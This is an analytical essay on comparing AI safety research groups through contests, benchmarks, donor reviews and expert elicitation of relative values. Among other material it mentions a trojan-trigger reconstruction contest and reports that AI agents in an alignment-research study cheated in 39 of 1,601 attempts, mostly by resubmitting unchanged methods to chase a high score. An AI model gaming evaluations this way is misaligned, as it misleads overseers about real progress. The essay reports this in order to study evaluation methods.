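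*Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a contest, run with the European Space Agency, in which participants had to reconstruct the triggers hidden in 45 forecasting models. The organisers told participants the triggers' size and effect. An auditor of a real model would know neither, and might not know whether the model contained a trigger. Many capable groups may not have thought the contest worth entering, because first prize was $600.

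### Fixing measurable failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) compared AI agents with human researchers on scored problems. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each one, they picked a small model that often behaved that way and three to five benchmarks (standard tests) to measure the failure.

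The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

If training raises a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7, the method has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The overall result is the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, which rewards methods that improve every benchmark. A method that closes 0.3 of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 0.3, while one that closes 0.6 on two and nothing on the third scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 0.4. A method also scores zero if it clearly damages the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

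Five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure. They read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. They then saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours, sharing their results as they went. They weren't allowed to use benchmark data or to train the model on answers from a stronger one. Their top-scoring methods reduced all ten failures and beat the untrained model on a further benchmark the agents had never seen.

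The 28 human researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, and had up to eight hours for each idea. Chen and colleagues turned each idea into code and trained the model three times with it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass that idea. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

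Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. Revision matters a great deal under these scoring rules, because a good idea gets zero if it slightly overtrains the model and the model fails the capability check. An agent that makes this mistake can train more gently on its next attempt.

The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the scores are noisy. If all 150 methods were equally good and luck moved each score with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it was. The best of four human ideas, about the average number per failure, would gain only about 3 points from luck, and less if averaging over three training runs removed some of the noise. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had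 resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a high score. Human teams could do the same in any contest that allows unlimited entries.

Anthropic's summary of the study makes the agents' lead over the humans look larger than it is. It reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception while the humans closed 20 percent. But the human figure is the average of six researchers' proposals, while the agents' figure is the final result of a long search, averaged over several runs. The same summary says that Claude's best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one. Both methods had the same central idea of training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives when asked plainly. That suggests much of the agents' advantage on deception came from being able to refine the idea.

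The study does give rough costs, which most contests leave out. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an idea that took the full eight hours. These figures leave out the chips used for training and the work of building the benchmarks and the agents' software. Chen and colleagues also say their participants may not represent the strongest researchers, since people at leading AI companies may have more resources and stronger incentives.

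### Separating skill from access

Chen and colleagues' study also shows that access can change a score when skill stays the same. They repeated the work on sycophancy with the same model but removed parts of the agents' setup. Without the forum where agents read each other's results, the agents closed 17.1 percent of the gap instead of 23.3. Without the initial literature review, they closed 20.7 percent instead of 29.4. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each of these was a single run, so the exact sizes of the differences aren't reliable.

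Real groups differ much more in their access. A team inside an AI company may be able to inspect a model's internal workings and its training data, while an outside group may only be able to chat with it. Suppose Group E, which has full access, finds 8 of 10 planted faults, and Group F, which can only chat, finds 5. E looks more skilled. Then the organiser prepares ten new models that are equally difficult and swaps the groups' access:

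| | Full access | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Group E | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Group F | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

F does better with either kind of access, which the first round could not have shown. The second round needs new models because the groups may have learned the answers to the old ones. A proper comparison would therefore be expensive, and it would need far more than ten models per round.

Equal access isn't always the right basis for a comparison. A company deciding which outside group should examine its next model needs to know what each group would do with full access. A donor whose grant won't change anyone's access should care more about what the groups can do with the access they already have.

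### Do safety scores measure safety?

A contest based on benchmarks also depends on the benchmarks measuring what their names suggest. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety scores rise as models become more capable. They combined each of 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of general ability into one capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark scored so that higher meant safer.

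| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, for research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

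Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied correlated closely with capability. A company could therefore raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a larger model and then advertise the increase as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The models in the study are now old, so the exact correlations may have changed.

This is mainly a problem when groups work on different models. If a donor compared two companies' safety teams by their latest products' scores on TruthfulQA, the company with the more capable model would probably win, whatever its safety team had done. Giving every group the same model to work on removes most of this advantage. Chen and colleagues did this and also checked for lost capability, but their check would reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. On five of the ten failures, the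 chosen method lowered the model's score for following instructions by 9.5 to 12 points and still passed the check. A group could win under such rules by making the model noticeably less useful.

The choice of formula also matters. Ren and colleagues looked at calibration, meaning whether a model is right as often as its stated confidence implies. Across language models, one common measure of calibration had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, and another had a correlation of only 0.20. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar contrast in R-Judge, a test that asks models whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. R-Judge's main score had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model called harmless had a correlation of only 0.16.

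R-Judge's main score is also easy to game. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested. A group that had to raise a model's score could do it by making the model more likely to answer "unsafe" regardless of the case.

Different safety tests can also produce opposite rankings. Wang and colleagues ran 18 models on three tests. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, where it got 4 percent of them right. AgentHarm's score doesn't separate refusing a harmful task from trying and failing, so a small model may look safe partly because it is incompetent.

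Wang and colleagues also nearly drew a false conclusion from a small sample. With seven models, doing well on AgentHarm seemed to go with doing badly on R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random sets of seven from those 18 had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative. Checking a contest's results against another measure with only half a dozen safety groups could easily mislead in the same way.

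Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, extended this kind of check to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Safety benchmarks that supposedly measured the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. The accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, tracked tests of reasoning more closely than it tracked other tests of bias, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. Desai and colleagues point out that low agreement doesn't prove a benchmark is bad, because two tests can reasonably define bias differently. But it means that an organiser could change the winner by choosing a different test. Using several benchmarks at once helps, and Chen and colleagues found that methods tuned on only one benchmark did not carry over to others.

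### Choosing which problem to solve

A contest gives every group the same problems, so it cannot show which group would choose better ones. Suppose Group E can solve 80 percent of the problems it is given and Group F only 50 percent. When they choose their own problems, E works on ones that would each add 0.02 to the stock of safety knowledge if solved, and F on ones that would each add 0.1. E would win the contest, but its expected output per problem is 0.016, compared with 0.05 for F.

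The findings on capability suggest one way a group could choose its problems badly. Ren and colleagues argue that if a safety property improves as models become more capable, researchers should usually work instead on problems that will persist. A group could do excellent work on a property that improves with capability and have almost no counterfactual value, because the next generation of models would have fixed the problem anyway.

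Contest organisers have to choose problems they can score, which may not be the most important ones. Chen and colleagues picked failures that public benchmarks already measured, and rejected any benchmark on which the untrained model scored below 0.05 or above 0.9. They contrast these failures with problems such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, where success is hard to recognise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of problems of this second kind. The main risk it describes is research that looks convincing but contains a critical error that nobody notices, so that people wrongly believe a model is safe. An organiser can't write an answer key for a question that nobody knows how to answer, so a group that specialises in such questions may never find a suitable contest.

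Some evidence suggests that skill at scored problems doesn't carry over to open questions. The agents that beat the human ideas in Chen and colleagues' study and those that wrote the two rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment both used Claude Opus 4.8. The two studies set different tasks, so they don't show why the results differed. But an agent working on a benchmark finds out within the hour that an idea has failed, while on an open question it has to judge for itself.

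### Will the results hold for more capable models?

The evidence on larger models is encouraging but limited. Chen and colleagues applied the agents' methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and the improvements remained. They also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's own safety training, had closed 72 percent.

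But Opus 4.8 was only two points ahead of Sonnet 5 on an index of general capability, at 158 to 156. The scores came from simulated conversations, which may not reflect how the model behaves in real use. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also warn that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days at a time. Each fix would then take much longer to test, and trying 150 methods and keeping the best would be far less practical.

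IARPA's contest gives a reason to expect rankings to change. Analysing a model's internal numbers worked best on small models and became much less effective on large, complex ones, while searching for the trigger did relatively well as models grew. A donor who backed the groups best at analysing small models could have been funding the wrong groups a few years later.

A contest can only use models that already exist, but organisers could keep the entries and run them again on each new generation of models. IARPA's rules would make this fairly easy, because official entries had to be self-contained programs that could retrain themselves on a new set of similar models. After a few generations, donors would at least know whether the groups that win on today's models tend to win on later ones.

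## What have reviewers found by weighing each group's work against its budget?

A contest can only compare groups on problems that somebody knows how to score. A reviewer who reads each group's publications can also consider its work on open questions and whether it chose good ones. From 2016 to 2021, a donor with a job in finance who writes under the name Larks reviewed most AI safety organisations this way every year, and used the results to decide where to give his own money.

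### How Larks's reviews worked

Larks read as many of the year's papers as he could, wrote a short opinion of each and grouped them by organisation. He asked the organisations about their finances and showed them drafts. He then compared each organisation's output for the year with its budget to get a rough sense of average cost-effectiveness. He concentrated on papers and mostly left out outreach, partly because it is hard to know who deserves credit when interest in AI safety grows.

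He also estimated how urgently each organisation needed money. In 2018 he used this formula:

years of reserves = (cash + grants) ÷ (next year's budget − funding already committed)

How long a group's money will last depends heavily on its spending plans, so a charity can look needier just by planning to grow. AI Impacts, a small group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, had just over $400,000. That would have lasted more than four years at its 2018 spending of about $90,000, but little more than one year at the $360,000 it planned to spend in 2019.

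Larks published his donation decisions in a simple cipher, so that readers could reach their own conclusions before seeing his.

### Four organisations in 2018

The 2018 review shows how he combined the research with the finances. The reserves for the last organisation below are calculated from its cash and target budget.

| Organisation | Yearly budget | Reserves | Larks's view of its year | Did he donate? |
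|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $4.8 million | 1.5 years | Published almost nothing | No |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | $3 million | 2 years | Impressive quality and volume | Yes |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | $1 million | 1.25 years | More papers than before, on an eclectic mix of topics | No |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) | $0.14 million, aiming for $0.5 million | 0.6 years | A lot of research for the money | Yes |

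Larks had given to MIRI for many years when it announced in late 2018 that it would not publish by default. He accepted that secrecy might be necessary, but researchers who had achieved nothing could also claim to be keeping secrets, and a donor could not tell the difference. He suggested that large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it, but he knew of no such arrangement and gave MIRI nothing that year. He based this decision on the evidence available to him, and MIRI may have been as productive as ever.

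Larks donated to CHAI even though it had two years of reserves and he thought one year was plenty. The quality of its research evidently mattered more to him than how urgently it needed money, but he had no fixed ratio for weighing the two.

He compared CSER with GCRI because both study several kinds of catastrophe and mainly write about strategy. He wasn't sure that GCRI had produced less in total, and it had spent about a seventh as much. CSER would have needed about seven times GCRI's output to match GCRI's average cost-effectiveness, so he could compare them without measuring either group's output precisely.

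The case for giving GCRI more money was less clear. It wanted to increase its yearly spending from about $140,000 to $500,000, so it would have had to produce about 3.6 times as much to maintain its average output per dollar. It planned to expand mostly by employing its part-time staff full time, which Larks considered fairly safe. But he warned that small groups often become less productive as they grow, because their early success may depend heavily on their founders. GCRI also told him things in confidence that may have affected his verdict, so readers couldn't fully check his reasoning.

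### What the reviews left to judgment

Larks wrote that he had once again failed to reduce the choice of charity to a science, and that the quality of papers was the hardest part to formalise. Several times, people he respected had admired work he thought was rubbish, or had persuasive objections to work he admired. He thought technical papers were much more valuable than essays on strategy, but as a non-expert he found the essays easier to judge. He did not generally check the proofs.

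His coverage also varied with an organisation's size. In 2021 he pointed out that he would review all of a small group's output if it wrote one report, but could only sample CHAI's. Judging one year at a time also caused problems. He had criticised CSER for producing too little, then conceded in 2018 that some of its newly published work might date from those earlier years.

He reviewed research from teams inside AI companies but did not compare it with their budgets. He praised several 2018 papers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but a small donor could hardly affect either team's funding, so he recommended them as places to work. By 2021 he thought that companies were doing a growing share of the best research. His method therefore became less useful for judging which groups were most productive, although it could still help a donor choose among charities.

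In *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*, Flint praised Larks for reading the papers instead of counting them, but disagreed with him about what makes research valuable. Larks believed that solving interesting problems helps partly by drawing new people into the field. Flint thought this growth makes deep work harder by default, because most people struggle to ignore the noise around them. A reader replied that researchers who want to do deep work can choose not to read everyone else's papers. If Flint is right, a group could deserve a lower score for attracting many newcomers, which Larks counted in a group's favor.

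Larks stopped after the 2021 review, in which he described problems that may explain why. The field had grown, he had less free time, and he was spending more of it collecting scattered information and less on analysis. He hoped to hire a research assistant. He had also acquired many conflicts of interest, some of which he could not disclose, and told readers to assume he might have one with any organisation in the review. In 2018 he had already listed friends at ten organisations. In such a small field, a replacement would probably have had similar conflicts.

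Larks also depended on the goodwill of the organisations he reviewed, because he needed their private financial figures every year. This gave him a reason to be polite, and he said that he usually ignored poor work instead of criticising it. After he published the 2018 review, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports other research groups, asked him to remove the section about it, and he reluctantly agreed.

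### Writing down the questions first

Sempere (2021), in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, tried to make the judgments more explicit. Longtermists give great weight to how their actions affect the distant future, and many of the organisations he looked at work on AI. For each organisation, he listed the questions that a numerical estimate of its impact would have to answer, then gave tentative answers. He had hoped to rank the organisations numerically, but the remaining uncertainties were too large and he had no satisfactory common unit for research in different areas.

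The evaluation of LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers publish, came closest to a measure of productivity. Sempere guessed that 100 votes for posts represent about two weeks of a researcher's work. On that basis, the 40,000 votes in 2020 represented about 17 years of research, or nearly three years for each of the forum's roughly six staff. However, the staff don't write most of the posts. If more than about two thirds of the research would have appeared elsewhere anyway, the forum added less than one year of research per staff member. The result is also proportional to the guess about votes, for which there was little evidence.

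Sempere assessed CSER by skimming the past research of the people on its website. He classed about 5 researchers as aligned with longtermist priorities, 4 as uncertain and 14 as unaligned or unproductive. This fits Larks's preference for GCRI, but the two verdicts weren't fully independent, since Sempere knew Larks's reviews and a colleague had already told him that something seemed odd about CSER. Readers of a draft called the assessment "almost unfairly subjective". It also puts researchers who work productively on something Sempere doesn't care about in the same category as those who produce nothing.

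The method did not work for large organisations. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that has since closed, had several teams with different aims and no recent annual review. Sempere said he had relied instead on the institute's status as a lagging sign of its quality. He had similar trouble with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank that works on AI policy. Its testimony to Congress struck him as thoughtful, but he couldn't tell whether it had changed any policy. He was tempted to defer to Open Philanthropy, a large funder that had given the centre $55 million in 2019 and another $8 million in 2021. A donor who does this is relying on the funder's opinion, which an independent evaluation is supposed to check.

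### Looking back at old grants

A reviewer can avoid some of these problems by waiting to see what a grant achieves. Sempere tried this with grants made in November 2018 and April 2019 by the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI safety and other long-term risks. Most of the money went to individuals, not groups. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest and searched online for the results of the other 23, without contacting many people.

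| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40 percent, which seems too low given his table. Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 percent, did at least as well as expected, and they received 41 percent of the money. If all six of the unclear grants succeeded, the rate would be 74 percent. He was at first inclined to count missing information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of these grants, he found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

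Even a precise success rate would not measure how much the fund achieved, because Sempere judged each grant against its own aims. One grant went to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected but noted that what mattered was whether the videos led to new researchers, donors or wider changes in society. One reader pointed out that nearly all of the fund's impact could have come from a single grant. A fund with one enormous success and many failures could then be better than one whose grants all went to plan.

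The reviewer can also make mistakes. Sempere later counted two significant errors and about half a dozen minor ones in this exercise. In another, he found significant errors in at least three of ten evaluations. He kept most of the verdicts on individual grants private because a wrong one could hurt a researcher who had taken a reasonable risk, but this meant outsiders couldn't correct the mistakes.

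### Did the verdicts hold up?

Flint doubted that anyone could easily say, even years later, which research from 2012 or 2018 had advanced AI safety. Nobody seems to have checked Larks's verdicts systematically, but a few can be compared with later events.

Larks appears to have been too pessimistic about the Long-Term Future Fund. In 2018 he noted that it had been slow to make grants and doubted that its new managers would solve the underlying problem. Sempere's results for two of the new managers' early rounds look reasonably good, and by 2021 Larks considered the fund's support for individual researchers so valuable that he chose the fund for his own donation. He relied partly on information the fund had shared with him privately.

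Larks's enthusiasm for Google DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds is harder to assess. The paper presents simple simulated environments for testing whether a learning system avoids problems such as harmful side effects. Larks called it excellent and hoped that testing on the environments would become routine, although he had found only one paper that used them among those citing it in the following year. Adoption was slow, but he couldn't tell whether the idea would influence researchers in some other way.

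In 2018 Ought was studying whether people could answer hard questions by splitting them into simpler ones, and Larks thought the project very valuable. By the time of his last review, Ought was building Elicit, an AI research assistant. One of its founders argued that this continued the same research, because Elicit also breaks large tasks into small steps that people can inspect. Whether Larks was right about Ought depends on whether that argument is correct, which a count of Elicit's users would not show.

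The meaning of a result can also change as AI improves. In 2021 Larks reviewed TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, and noted that more advanced models gave more false answers. Three years later, Ren and colleagues tested chat models and found that scores on it rose with capability. The two findings concern different models, so both may be right. But the benchmark, which in 2021 seemed to measure a problem that progress in AI was making worse, seemed by 2024 to measure one that progress was helping to solve.

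### Could AI safety have its own GiveWell?

GiveWell recommends global health charities based on detailed estimates of how much good they do per dollar. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (September 2025) asked whether anyone did the same for AI safety. He wanted estimates, even very rough ones, such as how much giving a particular organisation $10 million would reduce the risk of extinction.

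Michael Dickens, a researcher who has written about where to donate, replied that no such evaluator existed and that nobody could produce these numbers with anything like GiveWell's rigour. People would have to invent many of the inputs and would disagree about them, and small changes would change the results greatly. Sempere had already seen an example at a charity that prepares food supplies for global catastrophes. The charity's own model gave about 95 percent confidence that an extra dollar for this work was more cost-effective than one for AI safety. With Sempere's numbers, the same model gave about 50 percent.

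Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had previously worked at GiveWell, replied to Trazzi that estimates would go out of date quickly. A research topic can go out of fashion within a few years, and an organisation that works with one political party may lose most of its value after an election. GiveWell, by contrast, can use studies that took eight years to complete. She also thought there were probably fewer small and medium-sized donors who would respond to the results.

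Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, added some social reasons. Few people are good at this analysis, and publishing criticism in a close-knit field is unpleasant. Large funders already do some of this analysis, but they gain little from publishing it and risk embarrassment if they are wrong. Longview Philanthropy, for example, uses cost-effectiveness estimates when it advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. Smaller donors can't see most of what such funders know.

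Despite all his objections, Dickens thought that people should put more effort into quantifying their beliefs. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, considered a single set of estimates hopeless but saw some promise in conditional ones. An evaluator could state a set of assumptions, estimate what an extra million dollars would do if they were true, and then do the same with the assumptions of people who hold other views.

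The objections about uncertain inputs are strongest when the groups do very different work. If two groups both develop ways to catch models deceiving people, the value of each depends on how likely a deceptive AI is to cause a catastrophe. That probability affects both in the same proportion, so a donor comparing them can ignore it, but still has to judge which group's methods work better and what they cost. The donor would need to estimate the probability to compare either group with one that works on terrorism. Larks's comparison of CSER with GCRI was fairly convincing because the two do similar work, whereas ranking the whole field would require agreement on nearly all the uncertain inputs.

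The time a review takes is a harder obstacle to overcome. Dickens himself spent three months surveying AI safety for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The survey identified 77 organisations in the areas it covered, and he says he spent an hour on some topics that could have filled a doctoral thesis. To save time, he concentrated on neglected kinds of work instead of ranking groups. He favoured talking to policymakers and drafting legislation over technical research, which he thought already had more money and more knowledgeable grantmakers. His survey can help a donor decide which kind of work to fund, but it doesn't show which technical group is the most productive.

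Whether an evaluator is worth funding depends on how much money it influences. Suppose it costs $300,000 a year. If it influences $3 million of donations, it has to make them more than 10 percent more effective to do more good than donating its own budget too. If it influences $30 million, an improvement of just over 1 percent is enough. Larks avoided this problem by working in his spare time. After Sempere published his review of past grants, the head of the organisation that runs the Long-Term Future Fund suggested paying $2,000 for any evaluation that readers of one forum rated highly enough. That might produce more reviews, but readers' ratings are a doubtful test of accuracy.

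Recent efforts have been narrower than what Trazzi asked for. Some programmes, including AI Safety Camp, which trains new researchers, publish analyses of their own impact. Another researcher announced a plan to compare organisations by the people they train, their papers and citations, and their funding, which would have most of the same problems as counting output. In April 2026, Chen told Trazzi's readers that he and a colleague had published a cost-effectiveness analysis of people who make YouTube videos about AI safety. Manifund had no other analyses planned, though Chen said a project called grantmaking.ai was looking for people to do this kind of work on a larger scale.

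## How far do experts agree when asked for relative values?

Trazzi wanted estimates of how much risk each organisation removes, but these depend on inputs that nobody knows, including the baseline risk of catastrophe. Experts can avoid some of these inputs by only comparing groups. Two experts who disagree about the baseline risk would each credit the same group with removing a different number of percentage points of risk, but both would say that a group that adds 0.1 to safety knowledge is worth about 1.4 times as much as one that adds 0.07.

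Relative estimation means collecting many expert comparisons of the form "A is worth x to y times as much as B" and fitting a single scale to them. Experts can make these comparisons quickly, and dividing a group's value on the scale by its cost gives its relative cost-effectiveness. Whether the scale is meaningful depends on whether experts agree with each other, give consistent answers, and are right.

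### Fitting a scale to inconsistent answers

Suppose an expert says that A is worth 4 times as much as B, B is worth 3 times as much as C, and A is worth 6 times as much as C. The first two answers imply that A is worth 12 times as much as C, so no set of values fits all three. An analyst can still look for the values that fit best. Logarithms are convenient here because they turn ratios into differences, and because they treat an answer that is twice too high as exactly as wrong as one that is half what it should be. If a, b and c are the logarithms of the three values, the method of least squares chooses them to make this sum as small as possible:

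(a − b − ln 4)² + (b − c − ln 3)² + (a − c − ln 6)²

The answers determine only the differences between a, b and c, so the analyst can set C's value to 1. The two routes from A to C differ by ln 12 − ln 6 = ln 2. Least squares spreads this error equally over the three answers, so each log ratio moves by a third of ln 2, which changes the ratio itself by a factor of 1.26.

| Comparison | Expert's answer | Fitted ratio |
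|---|---|---|
| A to B | 4 | 3.17 |
| B to C | 3 | 2.38 |
| A to C | 6 | 7.56 |

On the fitted scale, C is worth 1, B 2.38 and A 7.56. A's value is closer to the direct answer of 6 than to the two-step result of 12 because the direct answer gets twice the weight, since either of the two steps could be wrong. The analyst can also give more weight to answers the expert is surer of.

The factor of 1.26 measures only how far the expert's answers contradict each other. The scale would have fitted answers of 4, 3 and 12 perfectly, even if all three were wrong.

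### Fifteen pieces of research

*Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, March 2022) reports a trial of the method with six researchers connected with effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. They compared 15 works, ranging from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's paper that founded information theory. An app showed them two works at a time and asked how many times as valuable one was as the other. It chose the pairs with merge sort, a standard procedure that needs at most 45 of the 105 possible pairs to sort 15 items. Each researcher spent one to two hours on the task.

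The six researchers ranked the works in fairly similar orders but disagreed enormously about how much more valuable some were than others. One researcher valued the best work at about 130,000 times the worst, while another put the ratio at about 4 trillion. On average, each researcher's values spanned 7.6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

The researchers also contradicted themselves. One said that a work was 33 times as valuable as another, but his answers about the works in between implied that it was 400 times as valuable (2 × 100 × 2). A second researcher took care to be consistent and mostly succeeded, but one of his ratios was either 10 or 50,000, depending on which of his comparisons were used to calculate it.

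Experts could agree on the order more easily because the works differed so much in value. Nearly anyone would rank Shannon's paper above a forum comment. Safety groups that compete for the same grant are presumably much closer in value, so experts might disagree considerably about their order.

A donor needs to know how much more one grant would achieve than another, not only which would achieve more. Suppose everyone agrees that a $1 million grant would achieve more than a $100,000 one. The large grant is the better use of money if it would achieve 30 times as much, but not if it would achieve only three times as much.

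The method of calculation may have added to the confusion. Sempere calculated each work's value relative to a reference work by taking the geometric mean of the results from every chain of answers that led steadily up or down from one to the other. In the example above, this makes B worth 3 times as much as C when C is the reference, but only 2.1 times as much when A is the reference. Least squares gives the same ratios whichever work is the reference.

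Some participants also weren't sure whether "value" meant everything a work had led to or only what would not have happened without it. Sempere had hoped to turn the group's answers into a standard unit of research value, but the results made him doubt that the group's average was close to the truth. He suspects that funders are just as inconsistent. He expected the six participants themselves to direct several million dollars of grants in total, partly by advising funds.

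### Nine grants for AI safety

Six months later, Sempere used a more careful procedure in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*. He again recruited six researchers, all friends or colleagues whose judgment he trusted, and at least four of them had taken part in the first experiment. They considered the grants above $10,000 that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018 to reduce risk from AI. Sempere counts nine grants but lists only eight. The ninth, a scholarship for Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, appears later among the results and is probably the support for two unnamed students that Open Philanthropy put at about $159,000.

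| Grant | Amount |
|---|---|
| UC Berkeley, safety research | $1,145,000 |
| Fellowships for AI researchers | $1,135,000 |
| Ought | $525,000 |
| Oxford University, global politics of AI | $429,770 |
| Wilson Center, policy seminars | $400,000 |
| Cohen and Krasheninnikov, scholarships | about $159,000 |
| MIRI, retraining programme | $150,000 |
| AI Impacts | $100,000 |
| Stanford University, machine learning security | $100,000 |

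This time the researchers answered a precise question. They estimated the counterfactual value of each grant relative to the others, based on what had happened since. A grant to an excellent project could be worth very little if another funder would have paid for the project anyway, so the question was more about Open Philanthropy's decisions than about the groups' productivity.

The researchers first read a short briefing on the grants, then made two sets of estimates. For the first set, they used the app again, but could now give ranges. A range of "1 to 10" meant they were 90 percent sure the ratio was between 1 and 10. For the second set, they filled in a tree in which Sempere had sorted the grants into five kinds. They compared each grant with another of the same kind, then compared one grant of each kind with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. After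 seeing both sets of answers, they gave a best guess. About a month later, they discussed the grants for an hour and made new estimates by dividing roughly 100 points among the grants. All this took each person two to three hours.

Researchers often gave incompatible answers when they used both methods. Five researchers used both on nine grants, and in 19 of the 45 cases the two ranges didn't overlap. If the ranges had been as wide as the researchers' real uncertainty, and the two methods had led to independent errors, only about one case in 45 would have had ranges that didn't overlap, though it might have been four or five if the ranges had very unequal widths. Each researcher had between one and six grants with incompatible ranges.

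The researchers were evidently much less certain than they claimed. Sempere also thought the ranges were too narrow, with many covering only a factor of ten. He suggested that some people may have been estimating a grant's expected value, an average over everything that might have happened, instead of its actual value. His instructions didn't make clear which he wanted.

Many researchers assigned most of the value to a single grant and considered several others close to worthless. Before the discussion, one of them gave 71 percent of the total to the Oxford grant, which went to the group now called the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and 21.2 percent to the scholarships. He valued the Oxford grant at 3.3 times the scholarships, but it cost 2.7 times as much, so by his estimates it was only about 1.2 times as good per dollar. A small error in either estimate could reverse that order.

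They also disagreed about how much harm a grant could do. Negative numbers have no logarithm, so neither least squares on logarithms nor a geometric mean can handle a grant with negative value. Sempere had not planned for this, and it badly distorted the combined estimates for grants that people rated sometimes above zero and sometimes below. Any scale made of ratios will have the same problem with safety groups, since some may speed up dangerous technology more than they make it safe.

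### Did talking make the estimates better?

After the discussion, the researchers mostly agreed. Their six final ranges for the Oxford grant all included the numbers from 48 to 54, though overlap is a weak test of agreement. The narrowest range was 48 to 90, one was −16 to 54, and another was 0.1 to 1,000, which would overlap with almost any estimate. The other three began between 20 and 41 and ended between 124 and 233. The person who answered −16 to 54 thought the grant might have done harm, which the person who answered 48 to 90 thought very unlikely.

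It is also hard to say how much of the change came from the discussion. The researchers used comparisons before it and points afterwards. By accident, the first results were means and the later ones medians, which differ greatly for a wide range. On the app's assumptions, a range of 1 to 1,000 has a median of about 32 and a mean of about 290. One of the six researchers missed the discussion and only read the notes.

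Sempere suggests that the estimates may have converged because people learned the same facts from each other, which would justify the convergence, or because they gave in to social pressure. He adds that some deference is useful, because a group that correctly identifies whoever knows most about a grant can improve its estimate by copying that person. On balance, he treats the convergence as weak evidence that the estimates were accurate. The briefing may also have contributed to the convergence, since it contained some of his own opinions, and a few participants complained about this.

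These explanations can't be distinguished using only one group's final estimates. If one persuasive person is wrong about a grant, everyone may agree on the wrong value, and their ranges will overlap just as much as if that person had been right. Sempere suggests asking a second group to make estimates independently. If discussion mainly spreads facts, the two groups' estimates should move closer together even if the groups never meet.

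Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, set up four panels of experienced reviewers for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Each panel discussed the same set of real grant applications. Reviewers on the same panel agreed more after the discussion than before it, but the four panels agreed with each other less. The members of each panel were evidently settling on their own idea of what a given score meant, as well as sharing facts about the applications.

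That result should lower a donor's confidence in the agreement about the 2018 grants, although scoring an application from 1 to 9 is a different task from dividing 100 points among finished projects. Everyone dividing points has the same total, so each group has less room to develop its own scale.

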